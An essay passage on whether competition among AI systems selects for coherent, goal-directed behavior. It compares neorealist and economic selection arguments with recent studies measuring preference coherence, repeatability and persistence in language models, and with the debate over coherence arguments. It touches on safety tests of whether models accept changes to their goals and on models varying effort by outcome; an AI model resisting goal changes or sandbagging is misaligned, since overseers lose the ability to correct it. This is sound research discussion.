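# Whether competition among AI systems would select for coherent goal-directed behavior

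## From the selection of states to the selection of AI systems

An AI system is coherent, roughly speaking, when a single ranking of outcomes could account for its choices. It is goal-directed when, across varied circumstances, it acts in ways that make a particular outcome more likely. Developers may train for both properties on purpose. Even if they don't, competition might leave mostly coherent systems in place, provided that many AI systems compete for users, money and computing power, and that a system that works against itself wastes what it gets.

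Economists made a similar argument about firms around 1950. Kenneth Waltz applied it to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism. Critics have disputed it ever since, and most of their objections concern the mechanism (which competitors disappear, how often, and why), so they apply to AI systems too.

### Rationality without rational actors

By the 1970s many scholars of international relations doubted that governments were unitary or rational enough for the theories built on them. Waltz largely conceded the point. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, quotes him writing that "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality", and shows that the theory relies on a process of selection instead. Leaders may blunder or give in to a domestic lobby. But states that ignore the balance of power tend to suffer for it, states that conform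 to successful practice tend to rise, and other states copy the ones that rise. Waltz called the weeding out of states "competition" and the copying "socialization". After enough of both, a theorist could treat the successful states as if they had calculated shrewdly, even if none of them had.

Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, whom Waltz's book never cites. They had faced the same problem a generation earlier, when growing evidence showed that managers did not, and perhaps could not, calculate the marginal costs and revenues that firms in textbooks set equal.

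*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins by assuming that no one has any foresight. Suppose thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict which road will still have traffic after a while, without knowing anything about the travelers' minds. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveler has changed course. Similarly, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. In Alchian's analogy, imitation, innovation and profit are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

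In this account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so a poor performer can succeed if the others are worse. Luck also plays a large part. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, tossing once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck. Alchian added that greater uncertainty improves the chances of the venturesome and lucky against the careful.

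In 1953, Friedman went further than Alchian. He argued that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, because a firm that did otherwise would be unlikely to last, whether its decisions were actually driven by habit, chance or anything else. This is a much stronger claim, because a firm can beat its rivals by being less bad than they are without coming close to the best possible performance. Competition among sloppy firms could therefore go on forever without producing one that behaves like a maximizer. The argument about AI requires something close to Friedman's claim, or else a reason to think that the rivals keep getting better. Friedman also allowed that a losing firm can survive for as long as outsiders keep putting resources into it, which matters a good deal for AI companies that depend on investors' money.

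### How often states die, and of what

Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing about how firms form ensures that more of them appear than can survive, so competition may not be fierce enough to leave only the best. Rendall notes that this objection applies more strongly to states.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. Her 2007 book, *State Death*, reports that nearly half the states on the map of 1816 no longer exist. The world then had about a third as many states as it does now, say 65, so one death every three years comes to only roughly one a year for every two hundred states.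 About half of the states that died violently later came back. Since 1945 states have almost stopped dying by conquest, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against it that the United States backed.

Even a low death rate could select for good judgment over centuries if the foolish states were the ones that died. The evidence on which states died is worse for Waltz than the raw count of deaths. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event history analysis, a statistical method that relates the risk of an event to time and circumstances. It found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, and that the relationship between power and survival was tenuous. Poland, which Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned between 1772 and 1795, had an unfortunate location. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who points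 out that in the Second World War Germany overran Belgium and Norway but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and who finds it hard to believe that Swiss and Swedish foreign policy was that much more skillful. Deaths of this kind reduce the number of states without favoring good judgment in the survivors.

All these figures depend on what counts as a state. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, admitted a polity before 1920 only if both Britain and France had sent it a diplomatic mission. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, describes widening the test to include polities that had signed certain treaties with either power. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *States and their international relations since 1816*, list 482 states, up from 363 in the first version of their register. The decline in state deaths after 1945 is also somewhat disputed. Lemke (2025),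 in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, looked only at the developing world and included contenders that hold territory without recognition. Death became rarer after 1945 for those contenders but not for recognized states, which is odd if a norm among sovereign states is the cause. Gleditsch points out in a note on the book that Lemke's definition of death is broad, since it includes cases where a territorial contender replaces the government. Counting AI systems presents the same difficulty, because a laboratory can discard any number of half-trained models without outsiders hearing about them.

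J. C. Sharman argued in 2015 that very small states survive in large numbers even though they can barely defend themselves. If the international system reliably eliminated weak states, few states like Liechtenstein would survive.

### Surviving and leading

Waltz replied that even in a market where firms seldom go bankrupt, their fortunes rise and fall, and the fittest more often get to the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but points out that it redefines fitness as success in gaining influence, and the traits that win influence are not the ones that keep a state safe. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept competing and gained great influence, but as Germany it failed in two bids for hegemony and was partitioned. Rendall compares great-power politics to the top table at a casino, where everyone has bet heavily,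 whatever their reasons for coming. If that is right, competition among states does select, but for expansion rather than the prudent security-seeking that Waltz expected it to reward.

Traits can also spread without any state being eliminated. Rendall borrows a distinction between "having babies", as when a state founds colonies, and "having students", as when others copy its traits. Among states, having students matters more. Modern nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, but Germany then copied it, unified, and eclipsed France, so the trait spread even though its first major carrier fell behind. Both routes require traits to persist for a while. Institutions and a settled strategic culture can preserve a state's habits, but a habit that changes with every new leader gives no consistent advantage for selection to work on.

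Waltz himself thought that dominant powers had often behaved badly. Mearsheimer's more basic complaint is that a theory that cannot predict how the great powers will act is unlikely to predict the outcomes those powers largely determine. Waltz could defend his theory with Alchian's argument that selection explains which types of firm become common, not what a particular firm will do. That defense works fairly well for thousands of firms but much less well for half a dozen great powers. AI has populations of both sizes, with a few leading developers and an enormous number of agents running on their models.

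### The terms, with a jar of sourdough

The sourdough starters in a small town form a *population*. Each is a jar of flour, water and live yeast. The owner keeps it fed and can give a neighbor a spoonful to start another jar. Some jars raise bread faster than others, and if a spoonful carries that difference to the new jar, the town has *heritable variation*. A jar that works fast only because it stands next to the stove doesn't pass on its speed. A jar and all its descendants form a *lineage*. A jar's *fitness* is the number of descendants it leaves, or the share of the population they come to make up. *Turnover* is the rate at which the town's bakers replace their jars.

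*Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some members last longer, or get copied more, than others. It doesn't require anyone to remove the rest. If the owner of a fast sourdough starter gives away fifty spoonfuls and the owner of a slow one gives away none, fast starters will soon be far more common in the town, even though the slow one is still healthy. A state can likewise survive without spreading, as Sweden does.

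### What it means to copy an AI system

A *model* here is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. What it does depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the outputs score well. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied exactly, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Further training changes the weights, and the changed version can be copied just as exactly. However, developers often make the next generation of a model by training new weights while keeping the data, methods and tests that worked last time, so any resemblance between generations depends on many human decisions.

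A *system prompt* is text that a model's deployer places before the user's words to set the model's role and limits. Copying a prompt or changing a line of it takes a second, but the same prompt can produce different behavior on different weights.

An *agent* is a model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a program or sending a message, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished. Copying an agent means copying its prompt, tools and any stored notes, along with either the weights or, very often, access to the same weights on a developer's servers. A copy made without the notes starts as the original agent did, before it had stored any.

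So a disposition to choose coherently could be in the weights, the prompt, or the surrounding software, and where it is determines which kind of copying passes it on. Two agents from rival companies may well run on identical weights, in which case any heritable difference between them must be in the prompt or the software.

### The argument in five premises

For competition to make AI systems more coherent, five things have to be true, at least to some degree.

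1. *Cost*: incoherence loses resources. A system whose choices conflict must end up with less money, computing time or custom than a rival whose choices agree. This is less obvious than it sounds. Rendall cites research on worker-managed firms, which depart from profit maximization, for instance by giving more weight to keeping people employed, and which often survive for decades against conventional rivals. The likely explanation is that such firms have productivity advantages that make up the difference.

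2. *Elimination*: those losses remove systems fast enough to matter. Heavy copying of the winners can do part of the same job by crowding the losers out. States die too rarely, and too much by accident of location, for this premise to hold well among them. A company can retire an AI agent in an afternoon, but quick removal only helps the argument if it falls mainly on the incoherent.

3. *Heritable variation*: systems differ in coherence and pass the difference on. Exact copying of weights makes AI systems far better at the passing on than states are. Whether they differ enough in the first place is less clear when so many share a model.

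4. *Target*: what competition rewards is coherence itself. Waltz expected a reward for prudence, and on Rendall's account the reward went to expansion. Customers and developers might likewise pay for high test scores or an agreeable manner, which could accompany coherence for a while and then part from it.

5. *Unit*: selection acts on the entity whose coherence is in question. Rendall's second charge against Waltz is that he overlooked competition inside states. Politicians survive by pleasing whoever keeps them in office, and in Thucydides' history the private ambitions of Athenian leaders after Pericles advanced their careers and helped to lose the war. In AI the unit might be a set of weights, an agent, an organization of many agents, or the company that owns them. Competition between companies could produce very coherent companies whose individual agents are as scattered as before.

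The premises differ in how much their failure would weaken the argument. If elimination is weak, the change may only be slower, and imitation may speed it up again. If selection acts on companies instead of agents, coherence may still appear, but in the companies. If the cost or target premise fails, competition does not favor coherence in particular, and faster copying and harsher elimination would only spread some other trait faster.

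## What coherent goal-directed behavior is and how it is measured in AI systems

Competition can select for coherence only if AI systems differ in it, and finding out whether they do requires measuring it. Researchers have measured at least four different properties that they call coherence or something similar, and a system can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four properties and two examples

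The strictest definition of coherence comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its standard form in the 1940s. An agent in this theory chooses among outcomes and lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome a known probability. Its choices are coherent if they satisfy four axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
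- *Transitivity*: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it prefers tea to water.
- *Continuity*: if coffee ranks between tea and water, some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good to the agent as a certain coffee.
- *Independence*: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it had attached a number, a utility, to every outcome and always took the option with the highest average utility. If tea is worth 10 to it, coffee 6 and water 0, it will give up a certain coffee for a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water, since that gamble averages 7. No such numbers exist for a commuter who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train. (Such a commuter may also be open to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades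 that ends where it began with less money, though it is disputed whether real agents lose much this way.)

The axioms don't limit what the agent can care about. What it wants can depend on the day of the week, as long as its ranking of outcomes takes the day into account. *Goal-directedness* is a separate property. A homing pigeon is goal-directed because it returns to the same loft from almost any place where its owner releases it.

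*Repeatability* is consistency between attempts at the same task. A student who takes the same exam thirty times and always gives the same answer to question 4 is repeatable on that question, even if the answer is wrong. *Persistence* is keeping to a task for as long as it lasts. A translator who spends a year on a novel needs persistence to keep details such as the heroine's name the same throughout.

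A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Its behavior is perfectly repeatable, and goal-directed in a narrow way. But it has no response to a gamble, or to a choice between warmth and a lower gas bill, so the axioms barely apply to it. It may hold the temperature for twenty years without persistence in the translator's sense, because nothing it does today depends on what it did last week.

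Suppose an AI assistant writes excellent software, and its answers to any number of questions about its preferences fit a single ranking. Its owner asks it ten times to speed up the same program. It rewrites the database code four times, rents a faster server three times, and gets sidetracked into tidying the comments three times. The assistant is far more capable than the thermostat, but its behavior isn't repeatable, and in three of the ten runs it doesn't persist either.

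### Stated and revealed preferences

Most research on the axioms in language models tests a claim by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, that models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world (one is "You receive a pet parrot") and had 23 models pick the better of two, answering only A or B. They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers, because the order of the options can sway a model's choice. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has a bell curve of utility with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of picking x over y is

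P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 percent when the two means are equal and approaches 100 percent as the gap between them widens. If the formula closely reproduces a model's choices, a single ranking accounts for most of those choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how often a model's choices among them were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choices made by coin toss would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

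These questions were hypothetical, and the models' choices had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required each of its 20 models to carry out the task it picked. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between pieces of professional work from GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the rate of circular preferences. Squaring that correlation suggests that capability accounts for a little under half of the differences between models.

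Part of the trend arises because some models strongly favor whichever option appears in a particular position, which produces circular preferences when the options are randomly ordered. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the GDPval tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered result because a circular preference is incoherent whatever its cause. That is fair by definition, but position bias is a narrow defect, and losing it doesn't make a model's values more consistent with each other.

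In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. For example, the versions of a statement about a river might range from slightly less polluted to clean enough to drink. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model picks the fairly clean river over a pay rise, it should not pick the pay rise over the drinkable river. The share of comparisons that the river wins should therefore never fall from one version to the next, and they counted how many of the seven-version sets met this condition.

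Across 16 model configurations, 59.5 percent of the curves passed. The models could order the rungs when they compared them directly, picking the better of two versions of the same statement 97 percent of the time. They failed to keep that order when an unrelated statement came between the two versions.

The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning. Reasoning here means the written working that many models produce before they answer.

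| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4 and hurt GLM-4.5. Larger models did not reliably do better. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, fairly old model, scored 60.0 without reasoning.

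These results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they seem to. A curve fails if any of its six steps goes down, even slightly, so a model that got each step right 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 61 percent of its curves. The same model can show very few circular preferences among random sets of three outcomes, most of which are probably far apart in its ranking, and still often misorder options that differ by a single rung. A flat curve also passes, because it never goes down. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study, but its average win rate barely changes between the bottom rung and the top, so some of its consistency may be insensitivity to what the ladder varies.

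The pass rate also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89 percent of the curves about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from, and people disagree about freedom much more than about whether species should survive.

The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the conditions one at a time in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and scored each condition from 0 to 1. Every model got a perfect score for preferring a portfolio that was better on both counts. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for several others. Models generally scored lower on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which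 requires that adding a third, plainly worse portfolio leave the odds between the first two unchanged. (This differs from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.) Those scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which again scored highest. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the first two, which would change its choice only if they were nearly tied.

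An agent that shops for a customer needs to assign dollar values to options as well as rank them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two questions: what is the most the person would pay for a single item, and how far would the price of one offer have to move before the person was indifferent between it and another? If a model says that a traveler would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both rooms cost the same, its answer to the second question should be $60.

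None of the six models gave answers that all fit a single set of values. The best fit was off by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of the comparisons. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people are notoriously inconsistent about what they would pay. The models were also judging a customer's preferences, so the results are evidence about how they handle those preferences, not about any values of their own.

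### Whether a preferred outcome changes behavior

A consistent ranking of outcomes would matter a good deal if the system worked toward the outcomes it ranked highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models did this. They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices in four areas, such as which countries' citizens to save and which policies to adopt. The rankings predicted choices held out from the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

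The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking of outcomes, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

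The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models were capable of writing better. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to do good work, the resulting piece won 76.8 percent of the time and had a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, though less.

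Promised outcomes can still affect the work, at least when they are of a kind that developers have probably trained models to avoid. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the quality of the writing dropped, and those pieces won only 40.5 percent of the time against pieces with no sponsor. A model might also have ignored the sponsor because it didn't believe in him, or because its training rewards equal effort for every user. Equal effort would itself be a kind of goal-directedness, toward doing the task rather than toward the outcomes in the survey. In either case, the survey ranking is a poor guide to what the model works for, which matters for competition because customers pay for the work.

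### Repeated attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what the errors of AI models consist of. If a model gets something wrong, does it get it wrong the same way each time? They used a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. Variance is the scatter of the attempts around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 when every mistake is the same and 1 when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

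Suppose two assistants each write a program ten times, and two tests check each version. A failed test counts as an error of 1 and a passed test as 0. One assistant always passes the first test and always fails the second. Its average error is 0.5, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other assistant passes each test in five of its ten attempts. Its average error is also 0.5, but its average result on each test is 0.5 away from a pass, so bias² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

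If the second assistant improves until it passes each test nine times out of ten, its error falls to 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, and its error-incoherence rises to 0.9. Yet any two of its attempts at a test now agree 82 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Error-incoherence describes the mistakes that remain, not how repeatable the system is overall.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, at least 30 times on each problem. The problems included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, tasks that involved repairing real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

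Models usually reason longer on harder problems, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning comes with more scattered errors. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more scattered in the longer half. A critic offered another explanation, unrelated to the model, that a short argument may be able to reach only one or two plausible answers to a given question, while a long one can reach several. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers observed the length of the reasoning but didn't control it. When they did raise the models' reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

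Others objected that the finding is trivial, since harder problems naturally produce more random mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests it is not, because more frequent failure alone lowers the share of variance. A hard problem could just as well produce the same mistake repeatedly, as a trick question does.

The results on size are more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but the same or slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that models learn the right target before they learn to move toward it reliably. Critics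 replied that the smallest models missed the target because they were too weak to do the calculation, not because they were aiming at a different target.

Most of the argument was about the word "incoherence". A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to everything gets a perfect coherence score on this measure, while a very powerful system that almost never fails could get a terrible one if its few failures were scattered. Critics therefore rejected the inference that future AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a shorter account of the study, Hägele and colleagues now refer to incoherence "in errors", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and treat the effect of length as their most robust finding. They also acknowledge, rightly, it seems, that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can detect about open-ended or hidden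 goals.

### Rating animals and companies

The phrase "hot mess" comes from an earlier survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the study. He wanted to compare AI models with other things that might have goals. Four acquaintances listed 60 organisms, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five other people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

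The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but hardly at all about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined several properties. Raters had to consider how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behavior, how well the behavior matched a consistent set of goals, and how free it was of self-sabotage. A large company with forty unrelated product lines could do badly on the first property and well on the last. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that people understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's, so a clever animal may look incoherent only because its reasons are harder to see.

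He made two suggestions that bear on selection. The raters judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, and he wondered whether evolution explains the difference, since extra intelligence persists in animals only if it improves their fitness. He proposed checking whether organizations that have survived longer are also more coherent. He also suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. A system whose capability doubles while that fraction falls from 50 to 40 percent would then be 60 percent more effective. He called the survey a pilot, and it can't establish any of this because its fifteen rankings and tasks were shared among fourteen people who all knew him.

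### Long tasks

Persistence has the least direct evidence. The software repairs in *The Hot Mess of AI* come closest to testing it. Agents worked for up to an hour and exchanged up to 250 messages with their tools, and their results varied more when they took more actions. The tiny models that imitated an optimizer also drifted further apart with each step.

Small deviations add up unless something corrects them. An agent that has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, and never corrects itself, has only about a 37 percent chance of still being on course after a hundred steps. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, and Hägele and colleagues found that the variance of o4-mini's answers was inversely proportional to the number averaged. But averaging can't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

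Results can vary between runs even when agents stick to their plans within each run. Ten agents might each follow a plan firmly, but if five of the plans are bad, the results will vary. Completion of long projects is a more direct measure of persistence, though it also depends on skill.

### How much existing systems differ

AI systems differ in coherence, but how much depends on the test. Circular preferences among random outcomes have nearly disappeared from the largest models, so competition would have few left to remove. Systems still differ widely on the ladder test and on irrelevant alternatives.

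The tests also rank models' coherence differently. In Wang and colleagues' study of 20 models, more capable models tend to have fewer circles. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest capability score in that study and GPT-5.4 ties for the highest, yet Llama narrowly beats GPT-5.4 on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, even when only GPT-5.4 can reason first. If coherence were a single trait, different ways of measuring it should give roughly the same ranking. Competition that rewarded one kind of consistency might leave the others unchanged.

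Some of the variation comes from a model's settings rather than its weights. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the ladder test by 33 points, while the scores of the seven configurations with reasoning on spanned only 22 points. The setting no longer distinguishes competing systems once they all have it on.

Much less is known about whether differences in the weights pass from one generation of models to the next, because none of these studies followed a line of models over time. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 come from one developer and share a version number, but with reasoning off, their scores on the ladder test range from 25 to 54 percent. This suggests that a developer's methods don't determine how coherent its models are, even within a single family.

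## Whether incoherence costs a system anything in competition

A system can contradict itself on a questionnaire without losing anything. Competition can eliminate it only if its contradictions make it lose money, computing time or customers. The money pump is the standard argument that they do.

Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train, and would pay a dollar each time to switch to an option she prefers. She starts with a bus pass. A dealer offers her a train pass for the bus pass and a dollar, then a parking permit for the train pass and a dollar, then the bus pass back for the permit and a dollar. She accepts each trade and ends up with her original bus pass and 3 dollars less, and after a hundred such rounds she would have lost 300 dollars.

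The commuter's circular preferences cause this loss only if the dealer knows about them, stocks all three passes, and has no rival who makes the same swaps for less. She also has to keep trading without noticing where her money goes.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The commuter, for example, might like swapping passes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. He ends up where he started with less money, but his choices still serve a goal, because he wanted to see Paris.

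Even a robot that lies on the ground twitching maximizes some utility function perfectly. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the robot in fact does, in every possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else. A function like this exists for any behavior, so we can't infer merely from the fact that a system maximizes expected utility what it will do, or whether it is goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

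Grace accepts the logic but thinks it proves less than people suppose. Coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out, and behavior that looks consistent can come from conflicting internal processes. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

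Her example with an AI assistant is closer to commerce. The assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original, an extra $52 a year. If the assistant is really trying to get its owner a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change, even though someone could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, such as one that values agreeing to offers. The gym could cause this loss without intending to, by offering three ordinary deals in an unlucky order.

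Grace sees three ways such losses could make AI systems more coherent: the agent reforms itself, its makers reform it, or coherent rivals beat it. She works through only the first, and says she expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through. This leaves a gap because Waltz's argument depends on the third.

It is hard for an agent to make itself coherent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace's summary for her research group, AI Impacts, says roughly that the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make it a priority, want to become coherent because of that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent that runs on a developer's servers usually can't change its weights, though it may be able to change its notes. An agent can lose to rivals without any such insight or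 motive, just as a firm can go bankrupt without knowing why, but only if its incoherence causes actual losses. An agent or its maker might fix the fault because a money pump is possible, while a rival gains nothing until somebody runs the pump.

Grace also guesses that becoming more coherent usually makes a system more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. A dealer could repeatedly sell it a red ball for fifteen and buy it back for ten, making five blue balls each time. The agent would most likely fix this by settling on a price of about twelve. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. It is much less likely to start valuing twitching or some elaborate sequence of trades.

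An agent that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is coherent, so it has no internal conflict to resolve. Its owner may still be annoyed if it pays $15 for a ball on a Tuesday when he had refused to pay $13. He would have the agent fixed because its values don't match his. Makers who fix such mismatches make agents more coherent only to the extent that their owners are coherent.

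Other critics of Shah argue that training that scores systems on results will penalize one that uses up its budget going in circles, even if going in circles maximizes some utility function. This seems right, and it is compatible with Shah's point. It gives a reason why outcomes come to matter to the system, which the mathematics alone does not.

### How much of a goal the argument needs

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah replied that she had misidentified the step he was disputing, which was the earlier inference from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about things". He thinks the argument for coherence holds if a system cares about things and those things are reasonably simple. But he thought a superhuman expert system, a program built from rules that specialists supply, might not care about anything, and he had similar doubts about GPT-3, a language model from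 2020.

Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, when outcomes sometimes affect a system's decisions, and having them strongly, when the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments give a reason to move from weak goals to strong ones, but that nobody knew how strong this pressure was. It probably disappears for a system with no goals at all. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or stay weak until the system is already close to a perfect maximizer. Human behavior suggests that the pressure can be fairly weak. Grace notes that people are still incoherent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that other pressures, such as the social benefits of hypocrisy, may have worked against coherence.

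Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, didn't think anyone knew what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer, because nobody can say what its preferences are without referring to its behavior. He compared utility to the health points in a video game. A designer can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a formal scale of health points would greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed but said it would be a bad guide for designing an artificial liver.

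Ngo's criticism weakens predictions about how AI systems think more than it weakens an argument about competition. The gym assistant's owner lost $52 whether or not anyone can define the assistant's preferences. However, an inconsistency that never affects spending or work puts a system at no disadvantage. Zhou and Ackerman found that the outcomes models ranked highest in a survey did not make them write better, so circular preferences in that kind of ranking would give a rival no advantage.

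One commenter also suggested that an agent might adopt a simple rule that blocks a particular money pump. The commuter, for example, could refuse to buy back anything she sold the same week. She would stop losing money to the dealer, but her preferences would still be circular.

### Gaps in preferences

Papers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or throw away things it values. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the ones people usually cite and concludes that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms to utility maximization without involving losses. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

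Completeness matters most to his argument. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign the album the same number as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

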